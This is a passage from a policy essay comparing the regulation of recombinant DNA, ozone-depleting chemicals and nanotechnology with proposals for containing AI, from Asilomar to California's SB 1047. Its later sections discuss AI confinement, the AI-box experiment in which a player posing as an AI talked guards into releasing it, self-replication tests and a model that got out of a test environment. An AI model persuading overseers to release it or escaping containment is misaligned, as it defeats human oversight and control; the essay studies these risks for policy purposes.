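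Many scientists, meanwhile, had changed their minds about the danger. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the committee that drafted the guidelines, circulated a letter in April 1977 arguing that they were stricter than the evidence warranted. According to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in Reason, which generally opposes regulation, 137 scientists at a conference that June signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. Kennedy eventually withdrew his support for the bill. The existing guidelines also reduced the need for a law, because federal agencies funded most of the research and industry was doing little of its own.

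In March 1977, it was reasonable to predict a statute with licenses and penalties that would cover both universities and companies. That prediction would have been right about the harm to be regulated and much of the technical content, since the main bills built on the NIH guidelines. It would have been wrong about the legal instrument, how strict the rules would be and whom they would bind. Predicting that the temporary arrangement would stay would have been more accurate, but hardly anyone seems to have done so.

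### How the rules came down

The 1976 guidelines were to be reviewed at least annually, but they contained no procedure for making changes. Fredrickson writes that they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while the science advanced. He also regretted that molecular biologists had written them without enough help from infection specialists, who knew how unlikely anyone was to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain.

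Rigid rules could make research less safe. Early in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. When the researchers realized this, they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was harder to use and less safe.

Two kinds of evidence supported loosening the rules. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to pool what they knew about *E. coli*, and they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. To test the original fear directly, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led a team that put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. The mice did not become infected.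 Some forms of the purified DNA could infect mice, but far less effectively than the virus itself.

The team ran this experiment under P4 conditions, and opponents sued in May 1977 to stop it. A federal court ruled for the government in March 1978, and the results came out in 1979. Fredrickson later observed in the preface to his memoir that the restrictions had hampered the experiments that could measure the risk. Such restrictions can prolong themselves, because nobody may relax them without evidence and they slow the research that would provide it.

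In December 1978 the NIH completely revised its rules, lowering containment levels in general and exempting the experiments that seemed least hazardous. Under a new procedure for further changes, anyone could propose one, the public had at least 30 days to comment, and the committee debated it in an open meeting before an official decided. The NIH then changed the rules about every three months. By January 1980, according to Distillations, nearly all experiments were at the lowest level of concern. This happened quickly because most experiments used the K-12 strain, so the NIH could loosen the rules for most of the field based on one conclusion about that strain.

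The guidelines still did not bind companies, but many followed them voluntarily. From 1980 companies could register their work with the NIH, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. Several asked the NIH for permission to grow cultures larger than 10 liters, which they needed to make insulin and growth hormone, and the NIH granted it. Companies had good reason to ask, because approval reassured the public and might have helped them in a lawsuit.

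Some of the scientists who had organized Asilomar proposed in 1980 and 1981 that the NIH make the guidelines voluntary for everyone. Distillations states that the NIH did so in 1981, but Talbot, an NIH official, still described them in 1983 as mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The NIH could also enforce them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorization. He lost NIH funding and had difficulty getting new grants for three years.

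The four physical levels remained in use after the fear that produced them had faded. In 1984 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the NIH published a laboratory manual with four biosafety levels, which resemble P1 to P4 but also cover natural microbes. Level 1 is for organisms that do not usually make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which are often fatal and have few treatments. The manual is only advisory, but a funding agency can require a laboratory to follow it, and a court could treat it as evidence of reasonable care. AI developers later borrowed the idea of biosafety levels for their own safety levels.

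### From accidents to enhanced viruses

Containment rules with the force of federal law came after a deliberate attack in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. Since 1996, Congress had regulated only the transfer of dangerous microbes. Within a month of the first death, it made possessing them without a peaceful purpose a crime, and in June 2002 it required every laboratory that held certain listed microbes or toxins, known as select agents, to register with the government. Staff who handle select agents must pass a security check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The rules apply to private companies as well as universities, and they require federal approval for some experiments that the 1976 guidelines had forbidden, such as using recombinant DNA to produce the deadliest toxins.

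The next worry was what became known as gain-of-function research, in which scientists made viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that somebody would copy the work. In 2012 the US government began reviewing federally funded projects that involved any of 15 agents and might produce one of seven worrying results.

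In 2014 CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. None of the accidents involved a virus enhanced in this way, but they gave critics of the ferret experiments a chance to push for restrictions, much as thalidomide gave supporters of Kefauver's drug bill a chance to push for its passage. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing such projects case by case, though it reviewed only a handful.

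The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that combined the earlier reviews and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime.

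The replacement came more than ten months late. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society and is likely to have any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- making the agent resist drugs or escape detection
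- making it more stable or easier to spread
- letting it infect new hosts or tissues
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

This list is almost the same as the one from 2012, but a match then led only to a review, and only for 15 listed agents, whereas since 2026 it has led to a ban for any agent. A forecaster who copied the 2012 list would have predicted the new policy's technical content very well, but not its strictness.

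NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition on this research. That is true of the category as a whole, but the 1976 guidelines had already forbidden recombinant experiments that gave microbes certain kinds of drug resistance or made plant diseases more virulent, and the new list covers both. The rules loosened until 1982, and a forecaster extrapolating from that trend would have expected those prohibitions not to return.

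A new independent body reviews projects that might produce a banned outcome and should give its advice within 90 days. A scientist who gets such a result unexpectedly must stop and report it within 24 hours. This reporting threshold is far lower than SB 53's, because it applies even if nobody is hurt and nothing escapes. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

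The policy's effect depends largely on how officials interpret serious harm to society. It prohibits dangerous research in all circumstances, but includes a footnote with instructions to weigh the harm against possible medical benefits. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, thought the policy might prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a news report. The same article reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

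These rules still don't cover most private research, 50 years after Kennedy and Javits asked Ford to close the gap. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, and the U.S. Government concedes that stopping all such research would require a new law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in a separate policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

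The NIH is also preparing to replace the guidelines that grew out of those it issued in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a biosafety policy for all research on biohazards, including natural disease organisms. The old guidelines used recombinant DNA as a proxy for danger, so they could cover a harmless bacterium with a frog gene but not an unmodified tuberculosis bacterium. The draft would correct this and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. It would still bind institutions only through their NIH funding. The comment period closed on October 19.

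### Whether Asilomar worked

In 1977 Watson called the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". David Baltimore, another biologist who signed the 1974 letter, thinks things would have been much worse without it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Grace's study, gives some support to both views in its summary of her findings. It says the feared dangers turned out to be effectively nonexistent, but the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general and plausibly averted regulation. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time.

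Supporters credit Asilomar with rules that were graded and could change as evidence came in. The grading worked from the start. Most experiments could go ahead at some level of containment, so results accumulated, and by February 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. A complete ban would have prevented those studies. Changing the rules was much harder until the NIH added a procedure for it in the 1978 revision, nearly four years after the conference. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of such a procedure did more damage than the strictness of the first rules. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by two or three years at most. The 2026 ban may be harder to revise because federally funded scientists cannot do the experiments that would show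 whether it is too strict, though the policy requires a review at least every four years.

Critics say that Asilomar focused on the wrong hazard and shut out the public. The organizers chose to leave out biological weapons just as the Soviet Union was starting a secret program to engineer disease organisms. But Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms still make more promising weapons than artificial ones, so discussing weapons in 1975 might not have led to better rules. The choice of experts was a clearer mistake, since a few more specialists in infection could have corrected the scientists' view of K-12 much earlier.

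Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, told the scientists there that society should decide how to weigh the risks against the benefits. *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law journal article, quotes Kennedy's objection that the scientists were making public policy "in private". Time's *Doomsday* reports that they left believing they had calmed people's fears, but then found newspapers printing scare stories. Yet when Cambridge's residents were given a say, they chose nearly the same rules. The 1978 revision put two outsiders on every local safety committee and more non-scientists on the national one, while the containment levels kept falling. Excluding the public seems to have made people trust the scientists less without changing the technical rules much.

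Across the five questions, the forecasts from 1975 to 1977 were most accurate about what the first rules would require and least accurate about what came later. The concern shifted from accidents with gut bacteria to theft and then to enhanced viruses. Regulators relied mainly on funding conditions throughout, and only the select agent laws bound everyone in the country. The rules loosened for about 20 years and then tightened. The first guidelines came before any accident, the select agent laws followed an attack within months, and the 2026 policy depended on a change of president.

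Two features of the case would be hard to reproduce with AI. Biologists could weaken their bacteria without spoiling the experiment, because they cared about the foreign gene, not its host's strength. An AI developer that weakens a model before testing it may remove the ability it wants to measure. K-12 also stayed the same organism while evidence about it accumulated. Developers replace their best models every few months, so 250 safe experiments with one model may reveal little about the next.

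## Ozone-depleting chemicals and nanotechnology from 1974 to 2017

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that the gas in spray cans would destroy part of the ozone layer, though nobody had measured any loss. Their prediction came from theory, like the fears that biologists took to Asilomar the following winter, but it turned out to be right, and in 1987 it became the basis of a treaty. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler predicted, again from theory, that microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control. No government made rules for such machines, although several regulated fine particles that were also called nanotechnology.

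### How a spray can destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They replaced flammable or toxic refrigerants and later worked well in spray cans. By 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, manufacturers were selling 2.3 billion CFC aerosol cans a year.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, and for the same reason almost nothing removes them from the air. They hardly dissolve in rain, and the sunlight near the ground lacks the short wavelengths that would break them apart. They drift upward for years until, more than 20 kilometers up, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

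Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which produces more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle for up to two years, according to the encyclopedia article *Ozone depletion*. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would lead to more cases.

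Molina and Rowland also estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the air. If factories release the same amount every year, the total in the air rises until as much breaks down each year as they release, when the air holds one average lifetime's worth of production. In 1974 it held about five years' worth, so the total would eventually grow tenfold if the lifetime were 50 years and thirtyfold if it were 150. Because the gas takes so long to rise, the damage would keep growing for some time after factories stopped releasing it. Waiting for visible harm would therefore mean accepting decades more of it. California's case for regulating AI before it does harm relies on a similar argument.

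### The first ban and the objections to it

In September 1974 Rowland and Molina called for an end to CFC releases. The following June a federal task force concluded that, unless new evidence removed the concern, the government would probably have to limit the two main CFCs to uses that did not release them. It thought restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978 if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. The Academy broadly confirmed it in 1976. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFC propellants in nearly all spray cans, and manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for the banned uses that October.

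The task force's date was nine months early, closer than any forecast of timing in the earlier cases. But its members came from the agencies that would have to write the rules, so they were partly describing their own plans. They were less accurate about the ban's scope, which left out refrigerators, foam and solvents.

CFCs were easy to regulate in spray cans, which accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could switch to butane and similar gases, which were cheaper, or to pumps and roll-ons. Oregon had already passed its own ban in 1975, and many customers had stopped buying CFC sprays. Refrigerator manufacturers had no comparable replacement for CFCs.

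DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. The industry argued that, until then, the government should not restrict a useful product because of a computer model that left out much of the chemistry, when nobody had observed a loss of ozone. Producers had an interest in delay, but the science was unsettled. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7 percent in 1976 to about 16 percent in 1979. It then fell to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, as laboratories measured the reactions more accurately. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting all CFC production, but it never adopted the limits.

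In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Parson argues that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts regulatory delay better than a new technology does. By 1974, CFCs had been on sale for more than 40 years, so many companies depended on them, and the chemistry linking them to ozone loss was new enough for scientists to disagree about it in good faith. Parson finds the same pattern with smog and acid rain.

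### The ozone hole and the treaty

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and share information but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had forecast this. Molina and Rowland had calculated only reactions between gases, and had warned that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. The hole depended on reactions on the surface of ice clouds that form in the polar winter. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical, but the worst damage came sooner than expected and in a different place.

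The ozone hole probably influenced the treaty less than people often assume. Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, two weeks before scientists announced aircraft measurements that linked the hole to chlorine. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said that the hole had played little direct part in the talks because its cause was still uncertain, though the delegates probably still had it in mind.

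The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level and, by mid-1998, to half of it. It weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, a common propellant. A ton of CFC-113, a solvent, counted as 0.8 tons. A country that used 100 tons of each in 1986 had to get from 180 weighted tons down to 90, but it could cut whichever chemical was cheaper to give up. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join.

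Someone who accepted the theory in 1974 could have predicted much of this. They could have identified the chemicals from the mechanism. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so a national ban could not solve the problem and some international agreement was likely. A few companies made nearly all the CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, so governments could control production without regulating refrigerator owners. Aerosols were likely to be restricted first because substitutes for the CFCs in them were already available in 1974.

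The schedule's 50 percent cut in CFCs was a compromise. The United States had proposed a 95 percent cut, while the European Community wanted to do much less. Earlier, the Americans had wanted a worldwide aerosol ban and the Europeans had wanted a limit on production capacity. Each side was proposing roughly the rules it already had at home. A forecaster in the mid-1980s could have learned more about these opening positions from national laws than from atmospheric chemistry.

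The later changes were even harder to foresee in 1974, especially the use of an ozone treaty to restrict chemicals that had been adopted to protect ozone. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to the start of 1996. In 2016 they agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. Hydrofluorocarbons contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone in this way, but they trap heat.

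### Machines that copy themselves

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* described assemblers, machines smaller than a bacterium that would build objects atom by atom. Some could copy themselves. If one took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and each copy did the same, there would be 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, after ten hours. Drexler feared that tough, self-copying machines might outcompete living things and consume them, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

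Drexler proposed doing the dangerous work in sealed laboratories small enough to sit on a desk. The Foresight Institute, which he helped found, explains that a wall one centimeter thick around a device a thousandth of a millimeter across is like a wall kilometers thick around a person. A spark of static electricity would be enough to burn up the device. Researchers could freely run experiments in the sealed laboratory and take out what they learned, but no hardware. This would not work for an AI model, because the model is information and can leave by the same route as the results.

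In February 1999 the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, a few miles from Asilomar, to write guidelines for nanotechnology research. The version it published in June 2000 states that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could make replicators depend on instructions broadcast from outside, or on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, much as biologists had weakened their bacteria. They could also encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it.

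The guidelines cited the NIH rules on recombinant DNA as evidence that preparing in advance can work. The nanotechnology guidelines were voluntary, but the group behind them hoped that governments might eventually enforce later versions through laboratory certification, surprise inspections and insurance requirements. The insurance idea came from Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued in a well-known essay that spring for giving up the most dangerous technologies. The group did not endorse a treaty, reasoning that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it.

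Other critics wanted to stop the work. ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops, warned in *The Big Down* (2003) of an "almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". The group called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials, which are ordinary substances made in extremely small pieces. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that it also wanted to shut down all research on molecular manufacturing, the atom-by-atom construction that Drexler had in mind. In April, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) complained that companies were scaling up production of nanoparticles while neither Europe nor North America seemed to have rules to protect workers or consumers from them.

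### What the law covered instead

A nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometers wide. Grinding a substance finer increases its surface area, which can make it more reactive. A gram of 20-nanometer particles has 50 times the surface area of a gram of 1,000-nanometer particles of the same material. Very small particles may also get into cells more easily.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the government in 2004. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and the industry representatives they spoke to had not raised the subject. Nearly all their concern was about loose manufactured nanoparticles. Carbon nanotubes, for instance, might be harmful in the same way as asbestos fibers. They recommended that factories and laboratories treat nanoparticles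 as hazardous until more was known. They also wanted nanoparticles in cosmetics to be independently reviewed for safety and disclosed on labels.

This was a much better guide to the law than Drexler's book. In 2006 Berkeley, California, required businesses to disclose the nanoparticles they made or used. The European Union's cosmetics regulation of November 2009 requires companies to notify the European Commission six months before selling most products that contain nanomaterials, and to supply safety data. Since July 2013 the ingredients list has had to show "nano" in brackets after the name of each nanomaterial. The EU approves sunscreen filters, colorings and preservatives before sale under a separate procedure.

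Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company has to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. In 2008 the EPA confirmed that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on its list was not new, because the molecules were the same, so companies did not have to notify it before making one. ETC Group had complained in 2003 that regulators were treating nanoscale materials this way. The EPA's rule of January 2017, which took effect that August, requires companies to report the nanoscale materials they make or process, including the amounts, uses and existing safety data, but does not require them to run new tests.

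Self-replicating machines led to no rules, mainly because nobody built one. Regulators had no manufacturer or product to oversee, and many chemists doubted that the machines were possible. No nanotechnology laboratory was waiting for rules on replicators so that it could resume experiments, as the biologists at Asilomar had been. Congress came closest to making rules in December 2003, when it ordered a study of responsible nanotechnology that could cover self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Six months later, Drexler himself published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, because a small factory could make products without any of its parts being able to survive outside.

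Confusion over the word "nanotechnology" may have helped move the debate from machines to particles. Open Philanthropy, a funder of scientific research, notes that the term covers nanotubes and certain microscopes as well as atom-by-atom manufacturing. Parson argues that when one name covers such different things, people may fight over the name and miss the differences in risk, but the British review separated these technologies fairly early.

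| Question | Ozone | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | The 1974 forecast correctly identified ozone loss from CFCs but missed the Antarctic hole | Drexler expected runaway machines, while the law addressed toxic particles |
| Whom does it bind? | As expected, mainly the producers, through national laws that the treaty requires | Makers and sellers of particles, instead of developers of replicators |
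| What instrument? | A national ban, as the 1975 task force expected, and later a treaty | Clauses in existing types of chemicals and cosmetics law, instead of dedicated rules for replicators |
| How strict? | At first weaker than Rowland and Molina wanted, and later a near-total ban | Mostly reporting and labels, far short of a moratorium or sealed laboratories |
| When? | The aerosol ban came nine months later than forecast, and nobody could have dated the treaty | After companies had begun selling the particles, and never for the machines |

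### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that both cases illustrate. While a technology is new it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. Engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed it in 1908, but nobody then could have predicted its effect on city air.

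Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this. He advised people to assume they would make mistakes, and to choose technologies that let them find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. This means keeping several alternatives open and avoiding large projects that take years to build and need their own infrastructure. This flexibility costs money, because large, specialized systems are often cheaper to run if nothing goes wrong.

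Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that the remedy still depends on prediction, because someone has to decide what to monitor and how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have known to measure it. Croy answers that ignorance is rarely complete. People in 1990 could say much more about the effects of electric cars than people in 1908 could about the effects of cars.

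The ozone case supports Croy. Molina and Rowland knew enough to justify control 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole, so people understood the harm before they saw it. Collingridge was right that established uses are hard to change. The United States removed CFCs from most spray cans within about five years of the warning, but new refrigerators took until the mid-1990s. The Montreal Protocol is also a good example of a correctable decision. Its members review the science at least every four years, and they can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without every country ratifying the change.

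But correcting a rule can do little about harm already under way. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, Rowland (1996) reported that atmospheric concentrations of some CFCs had already peaked, but he still expected large ozone losses over Antarctica every spring until the middle of the 21st century. Similarly, an AI developer could tighten its sandbox the day after a model escaped, but this would not bring back a copy that had already spread.

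Nanotechnology fits the first half of the dilemma better. Drexler's forecast came early enough to shape the technology, but it was about the wrong harm. If governments had shut down molecular manufacturing research in 2003, they could easily have reversed the decision, but it would have protected nobody from the particles already on sale. The reporting rules are closer to what Collingridge recommended, because they cost relatively little and produce the evidence regulators would need to tighten or drop them. Regulators still had to guess what to watch. Both the European and American rules use a range of 1 to 100 nanometers, so a slightly larger particle may escape them even if it is just as toxic.

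Parson concludes that governments will sometimes have to act before they understand a risk well, and should be able to adjust the controls afterward. This would shift power from elected legislatures to expert agencies, which he acknowledges is a real drawback. He groups AI with nanotechnology as technologies so loosely defined that rules can easily cover the wrong activities. Only a few companies make frontier AI, an advantage it shares with CFCs. However, nobody can calculate the harm an escaped model would do the way Molina and Rowland calculated the buildup of CFCs.

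## What people expected AI rules to be, 2002 to 2024

Like Drexler, early writers on containing AI worried about a machine that did not yet exist. They imagined one system, far more capable than any person, which its makers would keep on an isolated computer and question through a narrow channel. They wrote at length about how to isolate it but very little about law. Detailed legal proposals came only in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, governments had accepted or rejected enough of them to show how accurate the early forecasts had been so far.

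### One machine in isolation

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, tested whether a human guard could reliably keep an AI confined. He played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers, who played the guard and had promised not to release it. The first two gave in. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, and he lost two of three later trials, so the experiment proves little about guards in general. He concluded that developers should build a system that was safe to begin with instead of relying on confinement, but he did not propose a law requiring this.

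Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated isolating an AI as a computer security problem. In 2012 he described how a laboratory might confine a system while still asking it questions, and he suggested marking the computers with a warning symbol like the biohazard sign. In related work he proposed having expert boards review AI research proposals, modeled on the boards that review medical research. Research that might produce an uncontrolled general intelligence would lose its funding or be banned. His proposal resembles the NIH's arrangements for recombinant DNA and would have left the same gap for privately funded work.

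In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed isolation as one of several ways to limit what an AI system could do, and thought it most useful as a temporary measure during development. He thought governments might monitor or take over AI projects on their territory once they understood the stakes, and he discussed the Baruch Plan as a precedent for international control.

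These writers were right that developers would need to contain AI models. But they were mostly thinking of one exceptional project, and instead an industry developed in which several competing companies test a new model every few months and sell the previous one to the public. Legislators later had to consider questions that hardly arise with only one machine, such as which companies to cover and which incidents those companies must report.

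### A pause and a license

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. A week after its publication, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that six months was not enough and called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

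No major AI laboratory announced a pause after the 2023 letter, which asked competing companies to stop improving their main product. In 1974, biologists had paused only a few kinds of experiment.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the license. He also proposed outside audits and safety tests, such as testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. His testimony came more than three years before any model got out of a test environment. IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

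Licensing had several sources of support in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, calling for a licensing regime with guarantees of security before release. It also cites an April 2023 survey in which 70 percent of Americans favored having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a licensing body. A forecaster that autumn could reasonably have expected Congress to create a federal license, much as people in March 1977 had expected it to pass a recombinant DNA statute, but it did neither.

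### The standards proposed in July 2023

Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance. They thought licenses were suitable only for the riskiest work, and only if weaker measures seemed inadequate. They also warned that early regulation might lock in poor requirements, favor established companies and burden safety research.

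Under the proposed standards, developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities and measure how reliably they could control it. Outside experts would also examine it. The results would determine whether and how the developer could release the model. The developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, perhaps every three months. If a model posed severe risks that its developer could not reduce, the developer should withhold it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it. Further experiments might need a regulator's approval.

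The most useful part of the paper for forecasting containment rules concerns the period before release. A license to release a model, like the approval a drug needs before sale, would not cover a model that was stolen before release or used only inside the company. The paper therefore suggested that governments might also have to license development, and noted that experimental aircraft already need a special certificate for test flights. SB 53 later addressed internal use, but it required reports instead of licenses. The paper mentions sandboxes only as a way to make some tests safe to perform, and proposes no standard for building them.

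### The executive order and its threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government but not to obtain a license. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about securing supplies for national defense. The reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the finished model against attack, and the results of their safety tests. The tests had to cover whether a model could replicate or spread itself.

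Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report it. At full capacity, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for a model.

The order did not set a minimum level of protection, so a company with weak protections could comply by reporting them. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, explains that officials set the threshold at 10²⁶ because no publicly known model had used that much computation. GPT-4 had used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, about a fifth as much. The government wanted to learn what larger models could do and had not tied the threshold to a known danger.

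In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The threshold of 10²⁶ operations lasted longer, because California's legislators used it in both SB 1047 and SB 53. A forecaster could have predicted the number in California's law by copying the one in the federal order, even after the order was revoked.

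### Safety levels

In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published its own rules, which sorted models into AI safety levels loosely based on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic placed its own models there. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the definition of level 4 for later.

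Higher levels required stronger security and more caution about release. Anthropic promised to test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, including during training. It also promised to pause if a model reached a level the company had not prepared for.

The comparison with biology fails on the question that matters most for containment, which is what precautions to take. Laboratory staff usually know which microbe they are about to handle and can look up the right precautions. An AI developer has to test a model to learn how dangerous it is, so the developer must choose precautions for the test without knowing how strict they need to be.

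OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks. These commitments were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its own levels.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made several of these promises compulsory. It would have applied to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

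The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Casualties or damage on that scale also counted if a model caused them while acting with little human supervision, and if the same act by a person would be a serious enough crime.

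Many of the duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against unauthorized access and misuse, take reasonable care to keep it from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for such harm and when it would carry out a shutdown, and publish the protocol with trade secrets and sensitive details removed.

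The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it internally except for training and reasonable evaluation. Sandbox tests would therefore have come under the general duties of care and security, and the bill did not say how to build a sandbox. Its security clause was mainly about preventing people from gaining access to the model rather than containing the model itself.

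A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. The bill made this comparison "relevant but not conclusive", which is close to Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*.

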